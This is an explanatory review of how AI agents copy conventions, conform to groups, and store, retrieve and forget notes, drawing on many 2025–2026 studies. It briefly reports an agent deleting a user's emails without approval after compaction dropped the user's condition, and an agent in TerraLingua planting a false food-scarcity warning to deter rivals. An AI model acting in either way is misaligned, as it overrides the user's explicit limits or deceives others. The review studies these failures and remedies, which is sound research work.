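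Later studies found that parents do not copy neutrally. Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues (2012), in *You Name It*, examined Norwegian names over more than a century. The mixture of common and rare names fitted pure drift almost perfectly, but individual names rose and fell along smooth curves, and chance explained little of this movement. Newberry and Plotkin (2021), in *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture*, tracked names over time in the United States, France, Norway and the Netherlands and rejected neutrality. They found that parents tend to avoid a name once it becomes too common. In the United States, names given to more than 1 in 100 babies declined by about 1.6% a year, while names given to about 1 in 10,000 grew by 1.4%.

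Drift and other processes can leave the same mixture of common and rare variants, so the match between the usernames and the simulation does not establish that the agents copied neutrally. The measured response of each newcomer to the names it could see is better evidence, and birth records include no such measurement. De Marzo and colleagues also report that about two of the five most popular pieces changed from one day to the next, but they did not compare this turnover with their simulation. Some of the turnover may have had nothing to do with copying. For example, "OECD" was popular on 20 June, but the OECD was also a source of test questions, so agents could have named themselves after their task without seeing other agents do so.

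### Habits and the copying formula

The agents' wording departed from neutral copying in one respect. Even when a page showed only one form, some agents wrote the other. De Marzo and colleagues describe the behaviour with a straight line:

P(A | ρ) = μA + (1 − μA − μB) × ρ

Here ρ is the share of visible examples that use form A. The "floor" μA is the probability that an agent writes A when it sees only B, and μB is the probability that it writes B when it sees only A. In effect, the agent writes A with probability μA and B with probability μB whatever it sees, and otherwise copies one visible example at random.

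Suppose that successive groups of agents each replace all the visible text. The average share of A stops changing when agents write A as often as they see it. Calling that share ρ*,

ρ* = μA + (1 − μA − μB) × ρ*

and therefore

ρ* = μA / (μA + μB)

With floors of 0.06 and 0.03, for example, the resting point is two-thirds A. Doubling both floors doesn't change the resting point, but the population approaches it faster, because each round multiplies the distance from it by 1 − μA − μB. After n rounds, (1 − μA − μB)ⁿ of the original distance remains. The line that Perez and colleagues fitted to their chains is the same kind of rule, and the resting point plays the same role as a learner's prior in the convergence theorem.

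The floors for coined names summed to 0.09 on average, which leaves 0.91¹⁰, or 39%, of the original distance after ten rounds. The floors for habits summed to 0.28, which leaves 0.72¹⁰, or 4%.

| Kind of wording | Conventions | Fitted slope | Sum of the floors | Distance left after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names coined on the wiki | 2 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 39% |
| Near-synonyms | 7 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 7% |
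| Habits of style | 8 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 4% |

If everyone on a page started by writing the coined word R4, and the resting point were one half, the average share of R4 would still be 69% after ten rounds. A habit of style with the same start and resting point would be down to 52%. A coined word therefore continues to carry information about who wrote first long after a habit has reverted to whatever the model's training favours.

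The formula from De Marzo and colleagues supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that whoever writes first sets the convention for everyone who comes later. By that formula, even a coined name loses half of its head start in seven or eight rounds. A convention lasts much longer in a record that keeps its old entries, as the wiki did, than in one that shows only the latest. By the same formula, when a page grows from three uses of a convention to thirty, about 82% of the head start remains for floors that sum to 0.09, and about 54% for floors that sum to 0.28.

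The figure for coined names is an average of two conventions. De Marzo and colleagues began with 32 candidate conventions and dropped 15, including any whose rarer form made up less than 5% of uses. The remaining 17 were all still contested, so they could not include a habit so strong that nearly every agent shared it.

The fitted slope for habits, 0.86, is also higher than the formula implies. The formula gives a slope of one minus the sum of the floors, which is 0.72 for habits. For coined names and near-synonyms it gives 0.91 and 0.77, both close to the fitted values. Pooling eight conventions may explain part of the difference for habits. If agents prefer the first form in one convention and the second form in another, the pages and the new writers will favor the same form in each, and a single line through all the data will be too steep. In that case, the 0.86 overstates how much agents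 copied habits from the page.

### Could the agents have agreed without copying?

A habit shared from training could explain why the agents agreed, but not why they wrote R4 on some pages and #4 on others. The same population produced the page and the feed at around the same time, so neither a shared habit nor a sudden change in the agents would by itself make them follow the page when the two disagreed. Habit could still make them follow the page more than half the time if the pages in these conflicts happened to show the habitual form more often than the feed did. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the agents also followed the page more often than the feed for coined names, where habit is weak.

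The comparison does less to rule out causes specific to a particular page. Agents on the same task page often had the same task, so they had probably read similar questions and consulted similar data. If a statistics site printed "1,234", agents using that site might all write the comma, and their page would look consistent even if none of them had read the page. To rule this out, someone would have to give agents the same task and show them different pages at random.

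The simulation of the patchwork leaves room for such causes. In the record, the probability that two uses of a convention matched was 0.19 higher if they came from the same page than if they came from different pages. In the simulation, it was 0.15 higher. Copying with habits is therefore enough to produce most of the patchwork, but this result is not an independent prediction, because the floors in the simulation came from the same record.

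The logs show what text was available to the agents, but not what they read. An agent may have read only part of that text, and may also have read text from elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers kept finding other sites where agents had posted.

A username is also not quite the same as an agent, because a run can be renamed. De Marzo and colleagues argue that counting a renamed run as a newcomer can only weaken the copying they measured. That is true if the run moves to a page with different conventions. If it stays on the same page, it can see its own earlier words, and repeating them would look like copying another agent. Murtuza found that edits to a page close together in time came from the same name more often than chance would predict. Counting only each name's first choice excludes repetition under the same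 name, but it still includes a run that repeats itself under a new name.

An early version of Murtuza's analysis appeared to show coordination between different agents, with a probability of about 0.0005 that the result was due to chance. The test was circular because the program had already discarded every pair of edits by the same agent. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs involved different agents, so the test would have succeeded on any data. The corrected version instead showed the clustering within names.

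### When researchers choose what agents see

In the laboratory, researchers can control what an agent sees and test whether that changes what it writes. Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, adapted the conformity experiments of Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s asked people to compare the lengths of lines after hearing others give a plainly wrong answer. They showed 12 open models an image and asked which of two lines, colours or groups of dots matched a reference. They used only images that the model always judged correctly on its own, then added wrong answers from other supposed participants to the prompt.

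All the models gave more wrong answers when the group answered wrongly, and some agreed with the group almost every time. In such experiments, people's conformity typically levels off at three or four opponents, with error rates of 30% to 40%, but in most of the models it kept rising up to ten. Conformity also rose with the difficulty of the image, but a model's confidence in the correct answer made no consistent difference. Most models conformed more when the prompt told them that others would see their answer.

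Conformity also depended on how the prompt described the others. The model conformed more to scientists and judges, less to children and chatbots, and more to members of its own group, even if only an arbitrary letter defined the group. It is unclear which of these effects applies to the wiki, where the other writers were both AI agents and members of the same group.

Models conformed less when the others disagreed among themselves. For one model on the colour task, conformity fell sharply when 20% of the other answers were correct and almost vanished when half were. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) contrasts this result with an experiment by Liu and colleagues on multiple-choice questions, in which most models conformed more when just one of the others answered correctly.

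Those tasks had right answers, whereas R4 and #4 are equally good. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied arbitrary choices like this in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), published in Science Advances in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. Each agent in a group started with one of two meaningless options, "k" or "z". The program repeatedly picked an agent, gave it a list of everyone else's current options and asked which it wanted to support. Agents had no memory of earlier turns, and the prompt did not ask them to agree. Since models can prefer one label to another, the program kept swapping the labels at random. This removed the mild preference between "k" and "z" but failed with "yes" and "no", because the models preferred "yes" too strongly.

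The results followed an S-shaped curve:

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the difference in size between the two camps divided by the size of the group, so a 60–40 split gives m = 0.2. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is steepest at zero. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority.

β can be compared with the slopes of the straight lines from the wiki, because it equals the slope of this curve at an even split when P is plotted against the share of agents holding an option. At β = 1, an agent that sees a narrow majority chooses each option with a probability roughly equal to its share, as in neutral copying. At β = 3, an agent that sees 60% support for an option chooses it 77% of the time, so small majorities grow, whereas they shrink when β is below 1. For everyone to agree within a reasonable time, β must exceed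 about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which works out to about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

Groups of 50 agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while groups running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For most models β fell as the group grew, which limited how large a group could be and still agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the more capable ones generally had higher limits, so current models may well have no limit that matters in practice.

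The reason for the limit is disputed. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes it to perception. Agents recognised a 75–25 majority at every group size, but they became worse at detecting a narrow majority as lists grew longer. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia had considered a similar explanation and given models simple counting tasks of various lengths. They found no major difference between lengths, so they attributed the decline to the social setting of the prompt.

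Agreement is also harder when there are more than two options. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had agents exchange messages to settle on a number, with no reason to prefer one over another. The groups often failed to agree even when no agent was trying to disrupt them, and larger groups failed more often. Most of the failures were timeouts and stalled discussions.

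### Majorities that outlast their cause

Most choices outside the laboratory are not between meaningless letters. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, from immigration policy to cats and dogs. The curve kept its shape but shifted sideways by an amount h, which measures the model's own bias:

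P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

If β is above 1 and the bias is small enough, a group has two stable states, and in one of them most agents are on the side the bias doesn't favor. At β = 2, for example, the bias must be below about 0.27. A bias of that size has the same effect on an agent as moving 13 of every 100 agents to the preferred side. With a larger bias, the group always ends up on the preferred side.

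Both outcomes occurred in groups of 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B. Groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels ended up supporting renewable energy from any starting point. Groups choosing between classifying people by gender self-identification and by biological sex settled on self-identification if they started evenly split, but nearly always stayed with biological sex if 90% supported it at the start. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range with two stable states for this model, compared with about 30% for GPT-5 mini. The paper calls the state that goes against the bias "misaligned", meaning only that it differs from what the group would choose from an even start. The paper does not compare either opinion with human values.

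A group in this range can keep a majority after its cause is removed. On the second question, the researchers added 35 agents that always supported biological sex to 50 ordinary ones. The ordinary agents switched sides and did not switch back after the 35 were removed. Each ordinary agent saw a list of opinions that the intervention had changed, though none remembered the intervention itself. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents changed the majority only while they were present.

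Something similar could happen in shared software projects. ScienceAlert's *1000 ai agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* gives the example of a group of coding agents that keep choosing an inefficient function because it is already common in the code.

The formula fitted to the wiki has no such trap, because a straight line with a slope below 1 has only one resting point. A form that someone plants on the wiki therefore gradually loses its advantage. The difference may come from the task. Agents in the opinion experiments only had to read a list of choices and add their own, while the wiki agents were trying to pass on an answer and the wording was incidental. The difference may also come from the analysis, since averaging over agents or conventions with different biases flattens an S-shaped curve. If individual conventions on the wiki did follow steep curves, the formula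 would underestimate how long a planted word can last.

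## How agents choose what to store, retrieve and forget

The wiki agents read whatever page they opened, and the agents in the conformity experiments read whatever list the researchers gave them. Many agents also read notes from earlier work, and a memory system selects which notes they see.

Suppose an agent looks after a company's computers, and the nightly backup fails unless 20 GB of disk space is free. For another agent to benefit from this fact a month later, the first agent must notice it. The fact must then be included in a summary, saved in a store, kept through any revisions and deletions, and ranked above other notes in a search. The selector may be a model, a fixed rule, a measured reward, a storage limit or a person, and it can differ from step to step.

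### Noticing and summarising

The 20 GB limit might appear in one line of a long error log, and memory systems often discard such logs. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system that extracts lessons from an agent's past runs. Because web pages and other observations are so long, the system uses the agent's written reasoning about them instead. If the agent never mentions the limit in that reasoning, the lesson will probably omit it too.

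The next selection happens during compaction, when a summary replaces the full context. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a summary as a prediction of what the agent will need for the rest of the session. Some systems instead use a fixed rule that keeps, shortens or drops entries by type and position, without predicting what will be needed.

Summaries tend to keep a task and lose its conditions. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted message prompted it to continue, and it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had dropped the condition. Restating the condition after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions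 to 13, so an agent can also ignore a condition that is in its context.

The team then placed conditions of this kind in conversations of about 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. The compaction methods kept 17% of the conditions on average. The test was hard because each condition appeared only once, at the start. In one set of conversations, the methods kept about 90% at 10,000 tokens. But no method kept more than 28.6% of the conditions that occurred naturally in software tasks, which the team also tested.

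*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found a similar imbalance in real sessions between users and coding agents. Compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what not to do six times as often as specifications of what to build. An agent can often recover a specification by rereading its files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

Wang and colleagues tested a remedy in which a small second model reads only the user's messages and copies any conditions into a list, which the software attaches to the summary. Retention rose above 90%. On questions with two possible answers, the agent chose the permitted one 93% to 96% of the time, compared with about 54% after ordinary compaction, which is little better than guessing. The second model took between 0.03 and 13 seconds per conversation, depending mostly on how much the user had written. This remedy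 would not preserve the 20 GB limit, because that limit appeared in an error log, not in a user's message.

A memory file that a model rewrites in full after each task can also lose information, sometimes suddenly. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such file shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122 in a single rewrite. The agent's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved without notes. This single case does not show how often such collapses happen.

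ACE instead keeps notes as separate items. Models propose lessons and draft new items, and an ordinary program merges them into the file, so no step rewrites everything. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, file and other applications, ACE raised the average score from 42.4% to 59.4%. A version without the separate step for reflecting on past runs, and with only one pass over the training tasks, still reached 55.1%. On a financial labelling task, updates cost $2.90 with ACE, compared with $17.70 for the system that rewrote its whole file. However, ACE produces a longer file, which the agent must read at every task, although caching reduces that expense.

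### What the store accepts and deletes

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, compared rules for adding examples to an agent's memory. They used three agents running GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about hospital records by writing code, one predicted the path of a car, and one identified attacks on a network. Each agent started with 100 or 180 stored examples, and the software retrieved one to four similar examples for each new task.

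| What the store adds | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every completed task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that match the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, though only slightly for network attacks. This happened because the agents copied stored outputs, including their errors, and followed them more closely when the stored task was more like the new one. The agents then stored the new outputs, so they could copy the same errors again in later tasks. To measure this effect in the driving agent, the researchers retrieved the same examples but replaced the stored outputs with correct ones. Under the two looser rules for adding notes, the gap between the normal agent and this corrected version grew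 over time.

Filtering out wrong answers therefore works, but only with a reliable check. The strictest rule used an answer key in place of a careful human reviewer, and a deployed agent usually has neither. The language model was a cheaper judge and helped greatly with hospital records, but it left the driving agent doing worse than if it had stored nothing new. Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness in ACE. On the financial labelling task, an agent that updated its notes as it worked, without an answer key, scored 67.3%, while the model without notes scored 70.7%.

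Xiong and colleagues also tested two rules for deletion. The first removed notes that the agent had seldom retrieved over a set period. It cut the stores by 60% to 85% and never lowered accuracy by more than two points, so most of the notes were redundant. The second removed notes that the agent had retrieved several times with poor results. When results were graded against the answer key, this rule raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7%. When the language model graded them, the rule lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because grading mistakes caused useful notes to be deleted. Using both rules with the answer key reduced the hospital agent's store from 1,012 notes to 248, while its accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.9%.

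*ReasoningBank* depends less on the accuracy of its judge, a language model that labels each run a success or a failure. The judge was right 72.7% of the time on a set of online shopping tasks, and simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% gave similar results. The system stores short lessons rather than whole past runs. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself.

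ReasoningBank draws lessons from failed runs as well as successful ones. On the shopping tasks, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes alone, and 49.7% with lessons from both. The last difference is only about six tasks, which is weak evidence by itself. Failures helped less in two older designs. Adding them raised the success rate by 1.1 points in Synapse, which stores past runs, and lowered it by 2.2 points in AWM, which stores workflows. This makes sense if agents imitate what they retrieve, because a failed run is a bad example to follow even though it can serve as a warning. However, ReasoningBank only adds lessons, and these tests did not examine what happens when the lessons become outdated.

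### How a false note can win the search

*Generative Agents* introduced a retrieval score in 2023 that most retrieval-based memories still use, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026). In *Generative Agents* (2023), Joon Sung Park and colleagues simulated a small town whose residents ran on ChatGPT. A program logged everything each resident observed. Before a resident acted, the program gave every entry in its log a score:

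score = recency + importance + relevance

- **Recency** is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the entry.
- **Importance** is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives the entry when the program creates it. Cleaning a room received a 2, and asking a crush out on a date an 8.
- **Relevance** is the similarity between the entry and the current situation. The program represents each as a list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

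The program rescales each term so that the lowest value among the entries becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then passes the model as many of the top entries as fit in the context.

Suppose the maintenance agent is about to run the backup and has room for only one of the three notes in its memory. The first note is false, because a different program wiped the database.

| Note | Hours since last retrieval | Importance | Similarity | Score after rescaling |
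|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The backup script wiped the customer database!" | 48 | 9 | 0.70 | 0 + 1 + 0.83 = 1.83 |
| "The backup needs 20 GB of free disk space." | 48 | 3 | 0.80 | 0 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 |
| "Renamed a log folder." | 0 (just written) | 1 | 0.20 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1.00 |

The true note is the most relevant, but the false one ranks first because it scores higher on importance. It would still rank first if importance had only a quarter of the weight of relevance.

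The score doesn't measure whether a note is true, and retrieving the false note also makes it more likely to be retrieved again, because recency is measured from a note's last retrieval. If the agent runs the same search a day later, 24 hours have passed since it last retrieved the false note and 72 since it last retrieved the true one. After rescaling, their recency terms are 1 and 0, and the false note's lead grows from 0.58 to 1.58. Rescaling exaggerates the difference in recency, since the unscaled values are only 0.89 and 0.70.

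A false note can also lead to other false notes. In *Generative Agents*, the program has the model draw general conclusions once the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, so vivid events trigger this step sooner. The program stores the conclusions as new entries, with pointers to the evidence. If the maintenance agent concluded that the backup script was dangerous, that conclusion could remain in memory after someone corrected the original note.

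### Stale advice

A true note can also become false. If a software update raises the disk space needed for the backup to 50 GB, a search by similarity won't reliably rank the new note above the old one, because both mention the backup and disk space.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often a memory search ranks outdated information first, using 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. The store kept every version of each fact. When the search ranked notes by similarity alone, an outdated version came first for 53% of questions. Giving newer notes a higher score reduced this to 20%. Taking the two most similar notes and putting the newer one first reduced it to 5%.

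This improvement did not reliably make the answers more accurate. The answering model received five undated notes, which usually included outdated versions. Putting the newer note first raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6 from 61% to 68% but lowered that of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, from 56% to 33%. When Murshed reversed the order of the same five notes, the smaller model's accuracy rose by 14 points instead of falling by 23.

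Showing the year of each note raised accuracy to 94–96% for both models under either ranking. This adds almost no overhead, but the dates must be correct.

The other main remedy, overwriting old versions, raised accuracy to 97% or 98% and halved the size of the store. However, the software must detect when two notes concern the same fact. Murshed replaced full names in later notes with short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". The share of searches that ranked the current fact first then fell from 97% to 17% for software that looked for exact names, and to 71% for software that matched similar spellings.

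Overwriting can also destroy good information. Murshed rebuilt a system called ERASE, in which a model reviews the five stored notes closest to each new one and keeps, rewrites or deletes them. When the smaller model did the reviewing, it deleted facts about people and organisations that the new note did not mention. For 13% of the facts tested, the search returned no version of the fact.

Software can avoid this loss by marking an old note as invalid instead of deleting it, as long as its search uses the marks. Graphiti, a deployed memory system, correctly marked 157 of 179 outdated facts as invalid. Its default search did not use those marks, so the current fact came first only 35% of the time. This rose to 83% when Murshed put the valid facts first.

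These facts were simple, and the questions were directly about the current value. *STALE* (2026) uses 400 scenarios to test conflicts that are never stated outright. Models could recognise that a memory was outdated and still fail to apply the update. They were also easily misled by questions worded as if the old information were still true. A system that checked for conflicts when storing new information did substantially better.

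### Libraries of skills

An agent can also store a procedure. If the maintenance agent writes a script that frees disk space before each backup, the script can go into a skill library, a collection of programs or written instructions that agents search. The largest public collection holds about 100,000 skills, according to *Beyond Gain* (2026).

*SkillBrew* (2026) notes that Voyager, an influential agent from 2023, added skills to its library but never removed any. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) reports that retrieval repeatedly gets worse when skill libraries grow to a moderate size. Organising skills into hierarchies has delayed this problem but not generally solved it.

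Newer systems therefore test skills before keeping them. *SELM* (2026) accepts a change only if it improves the whole library's score on a set of validation tasks. When a skill stops being useful, SELM moves it to a "graveyard", from which it cannot simply return under the same name. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) protects new skills until it has enough evidence about them. It also rejects any new skill that closely resembles one it has removed as harmful. That exclusion is permanent, so a skill that a weak model misused would remain unavailable to a stronger one.

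These systems select skills mostly by measured performance, so they risk losing skills whose value the tests miss. *Beyond Gain* points out that a skill may make no difference either because the model already succeeds without it or because the model fails with or without it. A rule based only on gain treats both cases alike and may retire a skill for something the model still cannot do. The paper addresses this by testing the model without the skill. *SkillBrew* criticizes single scores more generally because they combine usefulness with the diversity and coverage of the library. A rarely needed recovery procedure could score poorly and still be worth keeping.

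Routine maintenance of a library can take little computation. *SkillOps* (2026) finds and repairs defects with fixed rules and barely uses a language model.

### Memory that several agents share

Notes can be useful to agents other than the one that wrote them. *EpiCon* (2026) tested a shared memory on eleven benchmarks. Average scores rose by 3.2 points when a different model used the memory, and by 4.2 points when the agent ran in a different harness, the software that connects a model to its tools.

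*MemCo* (2026) points out that the value of shared experience also depends on the environment of the agent that receives it. For example, the 20 GB note would mislead an agent on a machine with a larger database unless the note recorded where the limit applied.

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) studied memory shared among agents that serve different users. Its tests favoured condensing each agent's experience before sharing it, revising existing shared notes instead of only adding new ones, and searching personal and shared notes separately. However, the version that only added notes also extracted new lessons without access to the existing notes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of revision.

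### TerraLingua

These systems share notes among agents that persist. *TerraLingua* (March 2026), a study by Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, examined a population whose members die. Each run began with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid, all using a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Agents used energy at every step and gained it by eating. They died when it ran out or after 100 steps. They could also give energy away, steal it, or spend it on producing offspring.

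The program kept only the latest 250 tokens of each agent's private memory. An agent could leave information behind only by creating an artifact, a named text on the grid that others could read, edit, carry off or destroy. Some artifacts recorded where food was or proposed rules for sharing energy. One agent used an artifact to warn falsely that food was scarce in the south, and in its written reasoning it described a plan to keep rivals away.

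The standard condition, CORE, had scarce food and a prompt with minimal guidance. Most other conditions changed one feature of CORE. Each condition had five runs of up to 3,000 steps.

| Condition | Average survival of the population (steps) | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| CORE | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Agents cannot see existing artifacts (INERT) | 2,251 | 3.3 |
| Agents see the last 20 steps (LONG MEMORY) | 755 | 2.8 |
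| Prompt encourages creativity (CREATIVE) | 108 | 9.6 |
| Prompt gives only the physical rules (NO MOTIVATION) | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Plentiful food, and agents see the last 20 steps (ABUNDANCE) | 419 | 3.7 |

The researchers concluded that CORE best supported cumulative culture, because its populations lasted, kept producing artifacts and built on earlier ones. The longest chain of artifacts, each drawing on the one before, averaged 175 in CORE and 102 in ABUNDANCE, while chains in INERT stayed short. Agents encouraged to be creative produced the most artifacts per agent, but they neglected food and reproduction and soon died out. Showing agents more of the past also shortened survival, which the researchers attributed to having to process more text.

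The chain lengths are hard to compare because CORE populations lasted four times as long as those in ABUNDANCE and so had more time to build chains. The chains also depend on a language model's inferences about which artifacts had influenced which. The study also found that 41% of a community's members read its artifacts, compared with 6% of outsiders, but this difference is partly a result of the method, since the researchers used exchanges of artifacts to identify the communities.

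The larger problem is that cumulative culture requires improvement. The researchers measured the novelty, ancestry and complexity of the texts, but not whether later artifacts helped agents more than earlier ones. Populations that could not see artifacts survived longest, which the researchers again attribute to a lighter processing load. TerraLingua is therefore good evidence that agents elaborate on records left by dead agents, but much weaker evidence that their descendants benefit.

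### Memory files in the AI Village

The AI Village is a continuing project in which agents pursue goals such as running online shops, using a group chat, email and shared documents. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) is an outside observer's account of the project, which by then had grown from four agents to 27, running for eight hours a day. After 40 actions, an agent has to choose what to add to its memory file, and it summarises the file when it becomes too long. The next session begins with that file in the prompt.

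Kozobarich found that conclusions outlasted the doubts attached to them. A note that an agent has checked a document may survive after every detail of the check is lost. If the note is wrong, the agent can often catch the mistake within the same session by consulting its log of actions, but after several summaries only the conclusion remains. Other agents can then record it and base decisions on it.

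The agents also write handoff notes, onboarding guides and lists of lessons, but they seldom return to them. They later rediscover the same lessons, even though they can now search the Village's history. One likely reason is that the software shows an agent its memory file at every session, whereas the agent has to think of looking for a guide. The pages on the German wikis also outlasted their writers, but later agents had a reason to open them because the pages held answers to the test.

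## How success and selection change what is passed on

The agents on the German wikis copied labels roughly in proportion to how often they saw them. In other populations success matters too, because agents that earn more survive, attract imitators or write the advice that newcomers read. Such a population can change through selection, but also because newcomers alter what they learn. If most of them alter it in the same direction, the population changes even when success has no effect.

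### Selection and biased alteration

Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, distinguish selection from alteration. Selection changes how common each variant is without changing the variants, as when parents choose among names already in use. Alteration changes the variants themselves. Nobody retells Cinderella word for word, but narrators keep restoring the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother, perhaps because these are easy to remember. Most real cases lie between the two. Selection stops when everyone has the same variant, but alteration can continue. The transmission chains of stories and articles involved only alteration, since each learner had only one version to learn from.

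Biologists use the Price equation to divide a change in a population's average into these two parts, and *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* applies it to culture. It can be written as

Δz̄ = cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is a trait, such as the share of its money an agent gives away, and w is the agent's number of descendants in the next generation, including itself if it survives. The first term is selection, which is positive if generous agents leave more descendants. The second term is the average difference between descendants and the agents they learned from.

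Suppose twelve agents give away 40% on average, and the six richest, who survive, give 44%. Six newcomers each learn from a different survivor and give 52% on average. The new population gives 48%, a rise of eight percentage points. Selection contributed four points, because the survivors were four points more generous than the whole group. Alteration contributed the other four, because half of the new population gives eight points more than its teachers. An observer who saw only the two population averages could not tell how much each contributed.

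A neutral control repeats the experiment but picks survivors at random. Newcomers still learn from survivors and alter what they learn, but the selection term averages zero, so any consistent change comes from alteration. Single runs still drift by chance, especially in small populations, so the control needs many runs. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, gives the probability that a word with frequency p is missing from M random draws as (1 − p)^M. By the same formula, if twelve new agents each copied one of the twelve old agents at random, a strategy held by only one old agent would vanish 35% of the time.

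Researchers also use neutral copying as a baseline for people. In *Cultural selection drives the evolution of human communication systems* (2014), Tamariz, Ellison and colleagues studied four groups of eight people playing a communication game. Neutral copying explained the results less well than a model in which people kept their own signs until they met a better one.

### Agents that learned to imitate

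A language model can use written advice without special training, but earlier agents had to learn how to learn from others. DeepMind's Cultural General Intelligence Team identified what that required in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), and Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) published a revised version as *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*.

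The team used reinforcement learning, in which a program strengthens actions that lead to reward. Agents moved through simulated landscapes containing coloured spheres, gaining a point for entering a sphere in the right order and losing one for entering one out of order. The order was hidden and changed between episodes, so an agent had to find it by trial and error or by following an "expert", usually a program that knew the order. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right one time in twelve.

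The researchers measured transmission by comparing an agent's scores with and without the expert:

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ (A_half − A_solo) / E

E is the expert's score. The agent scores A_full when the expert stays throughout, A_solo when the expert never appears and A_half when the expert leaves halfway. An agent that ignores the expert gets about 0. An agent that follows perfectly but gets lost alone gets 0.75, since it earns the full score when the expert stays and half of it when the expert leaves halfway. An agent that also remembers the route gets about 1.

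In a small, empty world, training passed through four phases. The agent first explored with little success, then followed the expert, and then remembered the route after the expert had gone. Finally, it learned to find the order through its own experiments, so the measure fell back towards 0 while the score kept rising. Agents that trained without an expert never learned to experiment and avoided the spheres altogether.

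The researchers removed the ingredients of the training one at a time:

- **Memory.** Agents without it scored nothing.
- **An expert to watch.** Agents without one also scored nothing.
- **Attention to the expert.** An extra training objective made the agent predict where the expert was. Without it, the agent treated the expert as background noise.
- **Absences.** During training the expert disappeared and reappeared at random. Agents whose expert was always present could follow it but could not continue alone.
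- **Worlds of increasing difficulty.** Agents needed these to learn from others in complicated landscapes, though not in simple ones.

Either direction around the spheres earned the same reward, so the agent's choice of direction showed whether it was copying the expert. In 1,000 trials, every circuit the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown. When the expert demonstrated a wrong route, the agent copied that too, and it kept losing points after the expert had left. Bhoopchand and colleagues attribute this to training with experts that were almost always right.

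### Improvement over generations

Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, extended this work from one act of imitation to a series of generations. Each agent had several attempts at a task, and its chance of seeing a demonstrator fell steadily from 100% on the first attempt to zero on the last. During training, the demonstrator was a program that had access to the answer but was designed to make errors. In the tests, it was the best agent of the previous generation.

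The agents had to learn a string of digits, visit goals on a grid in a hidden order, and find a short route between cities whose positions they could not fully see. Later generations did better on all three tasks than an agent that learned alone. On the digit task, they also outperformed the flawed demonstrators from their training.

The demonstrators' accuracy had to fall in a middle range. Agents came to rely on demonstrators that were nearly always right and explored too little to improve on them, but they never learned to use demonstrators that were too random. The grid task, where following another agent is harder, needed more accurate demonstrators than the digit task did. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) describes a related trap for whole populations. When innovation takes a lot of resources, imitators can outcompete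 innovators, leaving less worth imitating.

Cook and colleagues also tested generations that were each a full training run starting from random weights. On the digit task, the second generation outperformed a single run that lasted as long as five generations. The researchers attribute this to primacy bias, a network's tendency to settle too early on what it learned first. Resetting part of the network also helped single runs, so some of the benefit of a new generation comes from starting afresh, but combining resets with social learning worked best.

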